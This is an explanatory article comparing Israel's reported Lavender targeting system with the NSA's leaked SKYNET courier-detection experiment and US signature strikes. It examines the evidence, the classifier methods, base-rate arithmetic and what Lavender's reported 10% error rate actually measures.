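# Lavender compared with the NSA's SKYNET program and US signature strikes

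## What Lavender, SKYNET and signature strikes are, and who compares them

Lavender is a computer system that the Israeli military reportedly used, from October 2023 onwards, to rate people in the Gaza Strip by how likely they were to be militants. After it became public in April 2024, several commentators compared it to two older American practices. One was SKYNET, a program the US National Security Agency (NSA) used to search Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. The other was signature strikes, drone attacks on people whose behaviour fitted a pattern that US officials associated with militants. In all three, a person comes under suspicion, and perhaps under attack, for resembling people who were already suspects. Any further similarity is harder to judge, partly because the evidence differs so much from one case to the next.

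Almost everything publicly known about Lavender comes from one investigation. Yuval Abraham, a journalist based in Jerusalem, interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with the system and published their accounts without naming them on 3 April 2024 in the sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. The officers said Lavender used mass surveillance of Gaza's population to rate people from 1 to 100. Spencer Ackerman, an American national security journalist, quotes the description of that rating as "expressing how likely it is that they are a militant" in Forever Wars' *Kill Lists In The Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. A companion program, Where's Daddy?, tracked them, and according to Democracy Now!, which interviewed Abraham, its purpose was to help the military strike them at home at night, with their families.

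Fortune (2024) cautioned the next day that the sources were unnamed and their claims unverified. Human Rights Watch (2024) also describes Lavender as rating people by suspected affiliation with an armed group, but it drew partly on press reports, so its account is not fully independent support. The six insiders are good witnesses to how officers used the list but weaker witnesses to how the software produced it, since an analyst can read a score without knowing what went into it.

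The evidence on SKYNET consists of documents, with no witness testimony. In May 2015 The Intercept (2015) published two NSA slide presentations leaked by Edward Snowden, a former agency contractor. *SKYNET: Applying Advanced Cloud-based Behavior Analytics*, which displays travel data from November 2011, describes a research effort across three NSA directorates, with MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard as partners. *SKYNET: Courier Detection via Machine Learning*, dated 5 June 2012, reports an experiment that tested whether analysts could start from a handful of al-Qaeda couriers' phones and find other phones whose users "behave similarly".

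The terms used in the slides also apply to Lavender. Metadata are records about a communication, such as who called whom, when and from which cell tower, but not its content. The NSA collected them in bulk from major Pakistani telephone companies. A selector is an identifier that an intelligence agency can search for, such as a phone number or SIM card, and the experiment covered about 55 million of them. The analysts used each selector's calls and movements to reconstruct a pattern of life, meaning a person's usual movements, contacts and routines. They wanted to know, for instance, who had travelled from Peshawar to Lahore and back in the past month, and whose phone was used only for incoming calls. They then ran a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to score new cases by how closely they resemble a category (here, couriers). The program flags anyone whose score is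 above a threshold, which somebody has to choose. Lowering the threshold flags more people and usually causes more errors.

The experiment's most famous result concerned Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose work included interviews with Osama bin Laden. The analysts wrote that the highest-scoring selector that travelled between Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to him. The slide labels Zaidan a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied to The Intercept. He already had a number in the US government's terrorism database, so the suspicion apparently did not originate with SKYNET. He was still running the bureau three years later. The two presentations are strong evidence of what the analysts tried, but they don't show what happened next. Neither describes a strike on anyone, and the NSA declined to answer questions about how it used the information on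 people the program identified.

A signature strike is an attack on people whose names are not known but whose observed behaviour fits a pattern thought to indicate militants. Anthony Downey, of Birmingham City University, defines it by its "as-yet-to-be-fully identified" target. A personality strike, by contrast, is an attack on a named person whom officials have identified and approved as a target. The American drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020 was one, though Downey calls it a "decapitation strike". Public knowledge of signature strikes comes from officials' statements and press reports. The term refers to a way of choosing targets, not to a particular machine. The pattern may appear in phone records or in what a drone crew sees on a screen, and a computer doesn't have to score anyone.

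### The Israeli military's denial

The Israeli military rejects the officers' description of Lavender. In a statement that Fortune carried in April 2024, it said it used no artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives or "tries to predict whether a person is a ...". It told The Guardian, with which +972 had shared the officers' accounts, that Lavender was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which quotes that reply, argues that the military's account and the officers' can be reconciled, and notes that the military does not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

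The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) posted the fullest version of the denial in June 2024 and last updated it on 19 October 2026. The IDF denies that Lavender and its sister tool Habsora ("the Gospel") select strike targets autonomously, calling the claim "completely false". It says Lavender organises information that analysts have already gathered and assessed, and helps them connect "data points relating to operatives in terror organizations". According to the IDF, a human analyst identifies each target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF also says a person's presence in the database "cannot be solely relied upon" to make that person a target.

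The IDF's April statement denies less than it seems to. The officers Abraham interviewed described people who approved Lavender's output with little scrutiny, not a machine that ordered strikes by itself. The rule that presence in the database may not be the only ground for an attack still allows it to be one of the grounds. The IDF also does not mention a rating. The accounts do conflict on whether Lavender rates the general population or only files what analysts have already concluded about known operatives. If it only files those conclusions, it infers nothing about anyone new, and the comparison with SKYNET's classifier fails. If it rates the population, the April statement was misleading. No outsider has seen the system. The officers' testimony that it rates people is the better evidence, because it is detailed and comes from several people, but it is much weaker than the documents that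 exist for SKYNET.

The German technology scholar Jutta Weber (2024) adds in *»Eine sorgfältig konstruierte Maschine der Gewalt«* (A Carefully Constructed Machine of Violence) that calling Lavender a database settles little, because somebody still had to decide which characteristics make a person a "Hamas activist" who belongs in it.

### Who compares them

Within days of Abraham's report, Ackerman wrote in Forever Wars that Lavender is "an AI for Signature Strikes". He described it as what he and others who had worked on the Snowden documents had warned mass surveillance would lead to. He argues that a state can rate a whole population only if it collects pattern-of-life data on everyone, that the rating measures how closely a person's habits match those of known militants, and that the military then treats the match as proof. He also objects to calling Lavender's misidentifications mistakes.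 The officers told Abraham that nobody had rigorously defined "militant", and in Ackerman's view Lavender accurately applied its operators' loose definition, on a scale they could not have reached by hand.

Ackerman's analogy is weaker on whether the targeters know who the target is. He hesitates to call such killings assassinations because the target is "not necessarily a person whose identity is known to the targeters". That is true of a signature strike, but in the officers' accounts Lavender produced names, and the military had matching home addresses. An officer might not know, however, whether the named man was a militant. By the usual definitions, then, a strike on a Lavender target looks like a personality strike on a person whom analysts had selected by signature, and neither American term was meant to cover that combination.

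Ackerman quotes Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, as an authority: "We kill people based on metadata." Hayden said it on 1 April 2014 at Johns Hopkins University, in a debate about surveillance with the Georgetown law professor David Cole. He was responding to Cole's quotation of Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, who held that with enough metadata "you don't really need content", according to Just Security's *Video Clip of Former Director of NSA and CIA*. Jeffery (2014), reporting for the student newspaper in *Experts discuss issues of privacy and security*, gives the wording as "with metadata" and includes the rest of the sentence: "but that's not what we do with this metadata program". Hayden apparently meant the NSA's store of Americans' phone records. Congress was then considering reforms to it, which Cole discussed when he wrote up the exchange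 in Just Security's *Michael Hayden*.

Even with the qualification, Hayden's admission still applies to other programs, but it doesn't specify how they used metadata. Officials can use phone records to direct a drone to a man they have already named, or to pick out a stranger because his calls resemble a courier's. Hayden's sentence covers both uses, but only the second resembles what Abraham's officers describe. His remark is therefore good evidence that the US used metadata to kill people, but not that a classifier chose the targets.

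In Common Dreams, the American antiwar writers Medea Benjamin and Nicolas Davies present Lavender as the latest in a series of kill lists that the United States drew up or helped others to draw up. The earlier lists they cite are the 5,000 communists whose names the US embassy compiled for the Indonesian army in 1965, the thousands of names that a centre in Saigon fed into an IBM computer for the Phoenix Program in Vietnam, and the lists behind Operation Condor in South America. Much of this resembles Lavender only in that it involved a list, since informants and embassy officers supplied many of the names and nobody inferred them from people's habits.

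Benjamin and Davies draw their closest parallel with the night raids and air strikes of US special operations forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, rather than with SKYNET or signature strikes. Under General Stanley McChrystal, these forces chose targets using a database of mobile phone numbers mined from captured phones. Raids in Afghanistan rose from 20 a month in May 2009 to as many as 40 a night by April 2011. Benjamin and Davies attribute the rise to commanders taking a system meant for tracking a small number of senior enemy leaders and applying it to anyone whose phone data suggested links with the Taliban. They see the same change in Gaza, where the list grew to tens of thousands. This is the most useful observation in their article because it locates the danger in people's decisions about whom to pursue, which better software would not undo. The parallel is limited because, by their own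 account, most of the civilians detained in the raids were soon released, while bombing a house leaves no chance to correct a mistake.

None of these three writers names SKYNET, though Ackerman comes closest by referring to the Snowden documents. Weber does name it among Lavender's American forerunners, but Lavender reminds her of a different one, the "disposition matrix", an Obama-era database that merged the CIA's and the military's kill lists and matched each name with the means of killing or capturing that person. In her view, both mine data for traits supposedly typical of terrorists, and both use search criteria so broad, for fear of missing someone, that false matches multiply. Weber also writes as if the leaked SKYNET documents described drone killings of innocent people, but they are two presentations that describe no such killings.

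E-International Relations' *Droned Lives, from Gaza to the World* asserts that with SKYNET and another program, Gilgamesh, the US military "did the same thing" as Israel with Lavender and the Gospel. The article gives no argument for this, and the comparison between SKYNET and the Gospel cannot be right, because the Gospel, as the IDF describes it, suggests buildings and other physical objects, whereas SKYNET scored phones to find people. Among these writers, then, one explicitly argues that Lavender resembles signature strikes, while its resemblance to SKYNET is only implied or asserted without argument. The Nation (2024) describes a different connection, an agreement among the Snowden papers under which the NSA routinely sent raw intercepts to Israel's signals intelligence unit. This shows that the two agencies shared data, but not that they shared a method or that any of the data reached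 Lavender.

### Three claims in one comparison

People who call Lavender another SKYNET, or signature strikes by computer, combine claims that could be true or false separately. One is that both programs used similar records to score people by their resemblance to known suspects. The NSA slides show this for SKYNET, but accepting it for Lavender means believing the officers over the IDF.

Another concerns error, because a classifier that is wrong about only a small share of people will still flag many innocent ones if it scores a whole population and its targets are rare. The size of this problem depends partly on how rare the targets are, and the two programs differ greatly in this respect. Al-Qaeda's couriers were a tiny group among 55 million selectors, while the IDF says Hamas has tens of thousands of militants in a territory of some 2.3 million people.

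The most serious claim is that a match led to a killing through the same steps in the American and Israeli programs, with the same human checks made or missed. There is less evidence for this on the American side. Even The Intercept wrote only that people killed in the drone war "may have been marked" by their phone patterns.

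## How the two programs score people by resemblance to known suspects

SKYNET's inference is easier to check than Lavender's because the NSA's analysts set out their method step by step in slides from June 2012. They searched for phones whose users behaved like known couriers. They chose not to use call chaining, which starts from a suspect's number and follows its calls to contacts and contacts of contacts. The results could therefore include a courier who had never phoned a known suspect, as well as anyone else who behaved like a courier.

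### The SKYNET experiment

The analysts scanned all 55 million selectors that had been seen in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. They used 80 features, numbers that summarise how a phone's user travels and communicates. The slides that The Intercept published illustrate only a few, such as the average daily volume of incoming voice calls and the number of different cell towers a phone connected to, which was higher for couriers than for typical Pakistanis.

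The analysts had seven examples of couriers, each consisting of a phone number paired with the identity number of a SIM card. Press accounts usually describe these as seven terrorists, but a courier who swapped SIM cards could account for more than one pair. The analysts drew selectors at random as examples of people who were not couriers, and assumed that all of them were innocent. That assumption was reasonable because even if there were 550 couriers among the 55 million selectors, a random draw of 100,000 would contain only about one of them.

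To test a detector, the analysts trained it on six of the seven pairs and checked how highly the remaining pair scored against the random phones, repeating this for each pair. Their first detector averaged the features of the known couriers' phones to get a centroid, and scored a phone higher the closer its features were to that average. It performed poorly. Results had looked better in earlier trials but became "much worse" against phones that had stayed in the region and did not belong to the United States or its closest intelligence partners. The earlier comparison group had probably been too easy to tell apart from couriers.

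A centroid also fails when there is more than one way to be a courier. If half of them never make calls and the other half make many, the average matches none of them. The analysts therefore moved to a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. The first might be whether a phone connected to more than 30 towers in a month and, if it did, the next might be whether it made fewer than two calls a day (both numbers are invented). The software picks the questions that best separate the known couriers from the 100,000 random selectors the analysts used. A single tree tends to fit its examples too closely, so the software builds each tree from a different random sample of cases and considers only some of the features at each question. A phone's score is roughly the share of trees that classify it as a courier's. This worked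 far better than the centroid, provided the analysts accepted missing half the couriers.

Seven examples were still very few, so the analysts looked for more. They searched Anchory, a collection of intelligence reports, for reports containing the word "courier" and an internal NSA code, and kept the mobile numbers in them that had "interesting" travel patterns. The measured false alarm rate fell further, but the new examples were weaker than the original seven. A number can appear in a report about couriers because it belongs to a courier's relative, and the slides don't show that anyone checked. The travel filter also makes the reasoning partly circular. If analysts pick examples because they travel the way couriers supposedly travel, the classifier learns the analysts' assumptions about couriers as well as how couriers actually behave.

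The same problem affects the main evidence that the classifier worked outside the test. When the analysts ran it on all 55 million selectors, 21 of the top 500 were already "tasked", meaning under NSA surveillance. The analysts took this as a sign they were on the right track. But according to The Intercept, the visible part of the list included supposed members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, members of Pakistan's own spy agency, and someone described only as a "Sikh Extremist". The classifier was clearly finding people who interested the NSA, but it is much less clear that those people were couriers.

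### Ball, Robbins and the journalist

The best-known criticism of the experiment came from Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, in a February 2016 Ars Technica article by Christian Grothoff and J. M. Porup. Ball said that there were very few known terrorists with which to train and test a model, and that if the NSA used the same records for both, its assessment of the fit was "completely bullshit". Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) quotes the remark, including the condition, but also reports that the NSA did not appear to have tested the program on new data. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* matches the slides more closely, explaining that the NSA showed the algorithm six of the seven.

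Ball's condition is therefore not met for the couriers, because the analysts scored each pair with a model that had not been trained on it. It could still be met for everyone else. The analysts trained the random forest on 100,000 random selectors, and the results table refers to 100,000 test selectors, with no indication of whether these were the same phones. If they were, the published false alarm rate is too low, because a random forest easily classifies a phone as innocent when it has been trained on that phone with that label.

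Ball was right about the numbers. With seven pairs, finding one more or one fewer changes the miss rate by 14 percentage points. If two pairs belonged to the same man, or to two men who travelled together, setting one aside for testing left a near copy in the training data.

Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* presents Ball's criticism alongside a reply by Martin Robbins in The Guardian. Robbins pointed out that a courier is someone who carries messages, not just any terrorist, and that the NSA wanted to find couriers because they might lead it to the people they served. He used this to defend the result critics had mocked most, the high score of the Al Jazeera bureau chief Ahmad Zaidan. Robbins argued that such a program should find people like Zaidan, a journalist who travels to meet al-Qaeda's leaders and returns with their words.

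Zaidan's career supports this and suggests that the match was a good judgement about his behaviour. He received several of bin Laden's taped messages, including one on a cassette that a man with a half-covered face handed him in 2002. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), he described journalists as "some sort of go-between" for parties that are not talking to each other.

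But the slide called Zaidan a member of al-Qaeda, not just someone who behaved like a courier, and his travel and calls could not establish membership. Peter Bergen, an American journalist who had interviewed bin Laden, told The Intercept that by the standard of contacts and access "any journalist who spent time with Al Qaeda would be suspect". The label apparently predated SKYNET, and the high score then looked like confirmation of it. If Zaidan counts as a correct result, as Robbins's defence holds, a high score shows only that someone moves and calls as couriers do, not how likely that person is to belong to al-Qaeda.

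Robbins was also right that the classifier was a small part of a larger system. The other set of slides at The Intercept lists "courier machine learning models" alongside simpler searches, such as those for people who often change handsets or switch off their phones. Some of these searches did use contacts, looking for travellers who were "one or two hops" from other suspects. In the slides, the process ends with a "human in the loop", who evaluates the travel reports and sets priorities.

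### Lavender's data and labels

According to Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine, *‘Lavender’* (2024), the software learns which characteristics known operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad share, then looks for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's population. Someone with several of them gets a high rating. The ratings supposedly measure whether a person belongs to either group.

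No list of these characteristics is public. The closest available source is a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. Sariel describes a "target machine" without calling it Lavender, and gives examples of what might raise a person's rating, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or moving house often. SKYNET's analysts also looked for people who kept changing handsets. However, Sariel's machine would use photographs, social media connections and battlefield information as well as phone records.

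In a 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University, "Col. Yoav", who ran the data science and AI centre of Israel's Unit 8200, also described using such a system to find new targets during the fighting in Gaza in May 2021. The Jerusalem Post reported that his unit took "original subgroups", worked out their close circle of personal connections, calculated features, ranked the results and chose thresholds. Intelligence officers' feedback then improved the algorithm. Yoav said the new methods helped produce 200 targets in ten days.

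Most of this could also describe SKYNET, except for the close circle. SKYNET's courier experiment avoided tracing suspects' contacts, whereas Yoav's system apparently started with those contacts, so a militant's brother could come under suspicion just for being in touch with him.

Human Rights Watch calls the method in Yoav's talk positive unlabelled learning, a kind of machine learning in which the developer has some confirmed members of a category and a large pool of people who might or might not belong to it, but no confirmed non-members. SKYNET started from the same kind of data, although the NSA's analysts used a crude version of the method that counted everyone in the pool as innocent. This similarity between the two programs depends on Yoav's system being Lavender, and Human Rights Watch claims only that it was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. Yoav's system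 may have been a predecessor, because Abraham's sources said that the army developed Lavender for the war that began in 2023, and Yoav's system was first in use two years earlier.

Emelie Andersin of Leiden University, relying on media reports in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, instead describes Lavender as supervised learning. Supervised learning in the usual sense would require labelled examples of civilians as well as militants. Abraham's sources mention only known operatives as training data, which fits Human Rights Watch's description better. Both descriptions may be partly true, since every candidate that an officer rejected could have become a labelled example of a non-militant.

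The distinction matters because militants are much less rare in Gaza than couriers were in Pakistan. If Hamas had 30,000 fighters, a random draw of 100,000 Gazans would contain about 1,300 of them, and a program that treated the whole draw as innocent would be learning from many wrong labels. Methods designed for unlabelled data can correct for this, on one condition. Let *x* stand for a person's features and *c* for the chance that the army already knows about a given militant. If *c* is the same for every militant, then

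P(known militant | *x*) = *c* × P(militant | *x*)

A model that predicts who is already known will then rank people correctly, because multiplying every score by the same number does not change their order. Calculating the true probability that someone is a militant also requires an estimate of *c*.

In Gaza, the known operatives probably did not resemble the people Lavender was meant to find. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, but the army now wanted Lavender to find them. If the known operatives were mostly senior, the program learned what senior operatives look like in surveillance data and then searched for people whose lives may have been quite different. SKYNET's analysts had a similar problem, since they could learn only from couriers the NSA had already found.

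The training labels were a more serious problem. A source who worked with the data science team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely, feeding in data from employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and including civil defence workers. The source did not regard the ministry's employees as militants, and warned that these choices made the program more likely to select civilians who communicated in similar ways. SKYNET's random forest could fail by matching the wrong person to a fairly specific category, whereas Lavender could select a rescue worker who did fit the definition its trainers had given it.

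Officers also changed the definition of an operative after training. B. said that they broadened it at times, and the machine then produced "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". Another source asked whether someone who helps Hamas without being on its payroll, or who left it years ago, should count. The 10% error rate that officers reported for Lavender therefore means little without the definition the checkers used.

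Lavender reportedly made some errors that were unrelated to behaviour, flagging people who shared a name and nickname with an operative or used a phone that had once belonged to one. SKYNET scored selectors and left analysts to work out who was using the phone, which is why the slide says only that the top-scoring traveller was "PROB" Zaidan. Lavender rated people, so any mistake about who owned a phone directly affected someone's rating. One of Abraham's sources said that Gazans changed phones "all the time" during the war, lending them to relatives or losing them.

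The IDF describes Lavender as only a database and maintains that its tools generate no intelligence that an analyst could not otherwise reach. Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the British defence think tank RUSI, writes in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that even if the tools only find correlations, analysts would still need to know how, and how reliably, they link information about suspected militants. That is a fair reply to the IDF, but a tool that only found correlations would resemble SKYNET much less than the one the officers describe.

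### Patterns that people write

Signature strikes also rely on resemblance, but as far as outsiders know, people set the criteria and judged who met them. The human rights lawyer Cori Crider disagrees. In The Jordan Times' *Killer algorithms*, she argues that the United States had few human sources in Yemen and admitted attacking people whose identities it did not know. She concludes that software must have been sifting intercepted signals for it, and that a human "almost certainly" fired on the software's recommendation. Her evidence shows that the Americans did not know whom they were killing, but not that a program chose the targets. Just Security considers it much more likely that metadata analysis was one of several sources that informed human decisions.

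A pattern is easier to challenge when a person wrote it. In SKYNET's slides, one of the analysts' questions was who travels to or from Peshawar every other Sunday. A colleague could object that plenty of traders do the same. Nobody can object in this way to a random forest, because its criteria are spread over a great many branching questions that no person wrote. Abraham makes a similar point about Lavender in +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, calling it a black box whose decisions the officers using it could not explain.

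All three practices rely on resemblance, which makes them especially dangerous for people whose work or family brings them close to militants. Only SKYNET and, if the officers are right, Lavender learned the pattern from examples and used it to rank a whole population. Someone then had to decide how far down the list to go. This kind of ranking always puts some people at the top, even when nobody on the list is a courier or a militant.

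## What the error rates mean when few people are militants

How many innocent people a classifier flags depends on the population it searches as well as on the classifier. The false positive rate is the share of people outside the category whom it wrongly flags. (The NSA's analysts called this the false alarm rate.) The miss rate is the share of people in the category whom it fails to flag. An officer looking at a flagged name needs a different number, the precision, which is the share of flagged people who really belong to the category. Working it out from the other two requires the base rate, the share of the whole scored population that belongs to the category. If *b* is the base rate, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

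precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

The numerator is the share of the population that the classifier flags correctly, and the denominator adds the share it flags wrongly. When *b* is very small, the false flags can outnumber the correct ones even if *f* is tiny. This is the base-rate objection to SKYNET, and some writers now apply it to Lavender.

### SKYNET's false alarms

The June 2012 slides, hosted by the American Civil Liberties Union, include a table of results. When the analysts trained the random forest on the seven known courier pairs, its false alarm rate was 0.18% at a threshold that missed half the couriers. Adding phone numbers from intelligence reports to the training data cut the rate to 0.008%. Across 55 million selectors, those rates mean about 99,000 and 4,400 false alarms.

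In his defence of the program, Robbins estimated that about 15,000 people were wrongly classified. He multiplied the lower rate by the whole population of Pakistan, which Popular Science gives as more than 180 million. The NSA scored only the 55 million selectors, so 4,400 is the better figure for the experiment. That figure counts phones, however, so someone with two phones could appear twice.

The precision depends on the number of couriers, and the slides include no estimate of it. Suppose there were 1,000, or one in every 55,000 selectors. The classifier would find 500 of them, so its precision would be about 0.5% with 99,000 false alarms and about 10% with 4,400. At the lower false alarm rate, the precision would be about 1% if there were 100 couriers and 53% if there were 10,000. At most of these values, the flagged phones would be useless as a list of couriers, though they might still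 help analysts decide where to look next.

Nothing in the slides suggests that anyone planned to act on a list that long. The analysts examined only the 500 highest-scoring selectors, a far stricter threshold. Of those, 21 were already under surveillance ("tasked"), compared with an average of 0.64 in a random 500, so the classifier found tasked selectors at about 33 times the rate expected by chance.

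That is less impressive than it sounds. Going by the random figure, the NSA was already watching about one in 780 of the phones it used for comparison, so tasked phones were far more common than couriers' phones are likely to have been. Only five of the top 500 were tasked before the analysts added the numbers from intelligence reports. Some of the rise to 21 may be circular, because a number that appears in a report about couriers is more likely than most to be under surveillance already, and the slides don't show whether the analysts removed those numbers before counting. Finding 21 tasked phones in the top 500 also doesn't mean that the precision was 4%, because some tasked phones belonged to people who were not couriers, and some of the other 479 phones may have belonged to couriers nobody had noticed.

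Seven examples are also too few to support figures as exact as 0.18% and 0.008%. The false alarm rate at a 50% miss rate is roughly the share of ordinary phones that scored higher than the middle one of the seven courier pairs, so a single pair largely determines it. In a test set of 100,000 selectors, 0.008% is eight phones. The miss rate is even less certain. If a detector finds four of seven couriers, the usual 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result) for the share of all couriers it would find runs from about 18% to 90%. Even this wide range assumes the seven were a random sample, but they were the ones the NSA already knew about.

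When the analysts added the extra numbers, the false alarm rate improved, but another measure in the same table, the mean reciprocal rank, worsened from 1/9.9 to 1/14. This measure is the average of one divided by each hidden courier's place in the ranking, so a perfect detector would score 1. With seven couriers, one in second place and the other six far down the list could produce a score of 1/14. The closing slide gives both false alarm rates but only the better mean reciprocal rank.

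### What Lavender's 10% measures

Lavender's error figure came from a different kind of test. According to the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine, intelligence personnel manually checked a random sample of several hundred targets that the system had selected, and found the system 90% accurate "in identifying an individual's affiliation with Hamas". Based on that result, the army approved sweeping use of the system about two weeks into the war. The article does not give the exact sample size.

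The checkers drew their sample from people Lavender had already flagged, so the 90% figure is an estimate of precision, the share of flagged people who were militants. It already reflects how rare militants are, so it needs no further correction for the base rate.

Barmettler (2024), in *When AI kills*, makes that mistake by treating the 10% as an error rate across the population. He supposes that 1% of people in an area are legitimate targets and concludes that the vast majority of those flagged would be civilians. His arithmetic is right for a 10% false positive rate, at which precision would be about 8%. But a system that wrongly flagged 10% of Gaza's civilians would have produced more than 220,000 false matches, about six times the number of names on Lavender's list at its longest.

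If the 10% error rate held for the whole list of 37,000, about 3,700 people were wrongly listed and 33,300 correctly. Calculating a false positive rate also requires an estimate of how many militants there were. If there were 40,000 among Gaza's 2.3 million residents, the other 2.26 million were not militants. Wrongly listing 3,700 of them would be a false positive rate of about 0.16%, close to SKYNET's 0.18%.

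The 40,000 is an assumption, but it can be partly checked. According to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, Israeli military intelligence listed 47,653 people as active in the two groups' armed wings, 34,973 of them in Hamas and 12,702 in Islamic Jihad, with a few in both. The list dates from May 2025, so it may include people who joined during the war. The journalists could not verify the captured documents behind it, and the army at first did not dispute their findings but later called the figures incorrect. With 47,653 instead of 40,000, the false positive rate is still 0.16%.

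### The same classifier in two populations

With the same error rates, SKYNET's classifier would be right far more often in Gaza than in Pakistan, because militants are a larger share of Gaza's population. If it missed half of 40,000 militants, it would find 20,000. With a false positive rate of 0.18%, it would also flag about 4,070 of the 2.26 million other residents. About 83% of the people it flagged would be militants, compared with 0.5% in Pakistan.

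But most of Gaza's residents are women and children, who should be easy to exclude from a search for fighters. If we assume that adult men were a quarter of the population, there were 575,000 of them, and 40,000 militants would make up about 7%. If all 3,700 of Lavender's errors were adult men, it wrongly flagged about 0.69% of the civilian men, or one in every 145. That is more than four times the rate for the whole population, and a fairer measure of the danger to a man living in Gaza.

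| Error rates used | Population scored | Members of the category | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKYNET, 0.18% false alarms, 50% missed | 55 million selectors | 1,000 (assumed) | 500 | 99,000 | 0.5% |
| SKYNET, 0.008% false alarms, 50% missed | 55 million selectors | 1,000 (assumed) | 500 | 4,400 | 10% |
| SKYNET, 0.18% false alarms, 50% missed | 2.3 million Gazans | 40,000 (assumed) | 20,000 | 4,070 | 83% |
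| SKYNET, 0.18% false alarms, 50% missed | 575,000 adult men in Gaza (assumed) | 40,000 (assumed) | 20,000 | 960 | 95% |
| Lavender, from the officers' 10% | 2.3 million Gazans | 40,000 (assumed) | 33,300 | 3,700 | 90% |

These figures are illustrations. The first four rows calculate precision from error rates, while the last works backwards from a reported precision. The 95% for adult men is too high, because SKYNET's analysts measured their false alarm rate on random phones. If they had compared couriers only with other men, more of the innocent phones would probably have looked like couriers' phones. A classifier trained on journeys between Pakistani cities would also be of little use in Gaza.

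The base-rate objection to SKYNET therefore does not apply to Lavender in the same way. In Gaza, perhaps one resident in 58 was a militant, so a classifier with a low false positive rate could produce a list of mostly militants. Anyone who thinks Lavender's list was much worse than that has to show that the officers' 10% figure is wrong or measures the wrong thing.

### What the 10% leaves out

Sampling error is the smallest problem. If the checkers looked at 300 names and judged 10% of them wrong, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6.6% to 13.4%, which is about 2,400 to 5,000 errors on a list of 37,000. Several hundred names is a respectable sample and far better evidence than SKYNET's seven pairs, provided the checkers chose them at random.

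There is reason to doubt that the whole list was 90% accurate. The sources described the 37,000 as suspected Hamas militants, most of them junior. If they were all from Hamas, 90% accuracy would mean 33,300 correct names, or 95% of the Hamas operatives in the later intelligence database. That would be a surprisingly high share for a program the army built because it did not know who the junior operatives were. The list may have included many members of Islamic Jihad, which would make the result less surprising. Otherwise, either the full list was less accurate than the sample or the checkers counted people outside the armed wing as correct. The officers' accounts give reason to suspect both.

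The army checked the sample once, presumably at one threshold, but officers kept changing the threshold. The senior officer B. told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that the figure of 37,000 was a peak.

Lowering the threshold adds people with lower scores, who are less likely to be militants if the scores are informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a list of 20,000 names was 90% correct, and that officers then added 17,000 more people, of whom only 60% were militants. The whole list would be 76% correct, with 8,800 errors instead of the 3,700 expected at a 10% error rate. The chance of a mistake would be 40% for the added people, so an officer who still assumed 10% would underestimate the risk for those with the weakest evidence against them. One source, describing the protocol when an officer wasn't sure the machine was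 right, said "you know that statistically it's fine," but that was true, at best, of the list as a whole.

The checkers' definition of a correct identification matters even more. The article describes the test as one of affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere it describes the wrong 10% as people who were not in Hamas's military wing. These standards differ because Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a police officer could be affiliated with Hamas without being a fighter. If the checkers tested only for affiliation, some of the people they counted as correct were civilians. If one in five of those 33,300 people were civilians, the list would contain about 10,400 people who were not fighters, or 28%. Lavender's training data reportedly included civil defence workers, so the checkers may have used the same loose definition, in which case their check could not have exposed the problem.

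The army's later count of militants it had killed also depended heavily on the standard of proof. Its Southern Command had estimated about 17,000, without a list of names. Military intelligence then counted only named individuals and found about 8,900, including 1,570 recorded as probably dead. Sources told +972 Magazine that the true total was probably higher than 8,900, since some dead fighters could not be identified. Even so, a gap that large makes it hard to accept "90% accurate" without knowing what evidence the checkers required.

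Lavender could also correctly identify a Hamas member whose phone someone else was using. B. said targets had often given their phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man", and that this accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes. If the checkers asked only whether the named man belonged to Hamas, they would have marked such a case as correct, even though the army could have bombed someone else. If they counted these cases as errors, the error rate would have risen as more phones changed hands during the war.

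### Whether the army set 10% as a limit

According to +972, the army measured the 10% error rate first and then approved wider use of Lavender. Ynetnews, relaying The Guardian's version of the same testimony, gives the same order. In both accounts, the army accepted 10% after seeing the result, which differs from setting 10% as a limit beforehand. Neither account says what result would have led it to refuse. Some sources nevertheless treat the 10% as a tolerance. Noah Sylvia at RUSI takes +972's report to mean that the army considered a 10% misidentification rate tolerable, and *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) calls it an "identification error margin". One of the intelligence officers also spoke of being willing to accept the margin of error.

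+972 Magazine's original article, last edited in February 2026, still reports errors in approximately 10% of cases. Sania and colleagues also rely on this figure, while listing Lavender among the systems for which little information about evaluation is public.

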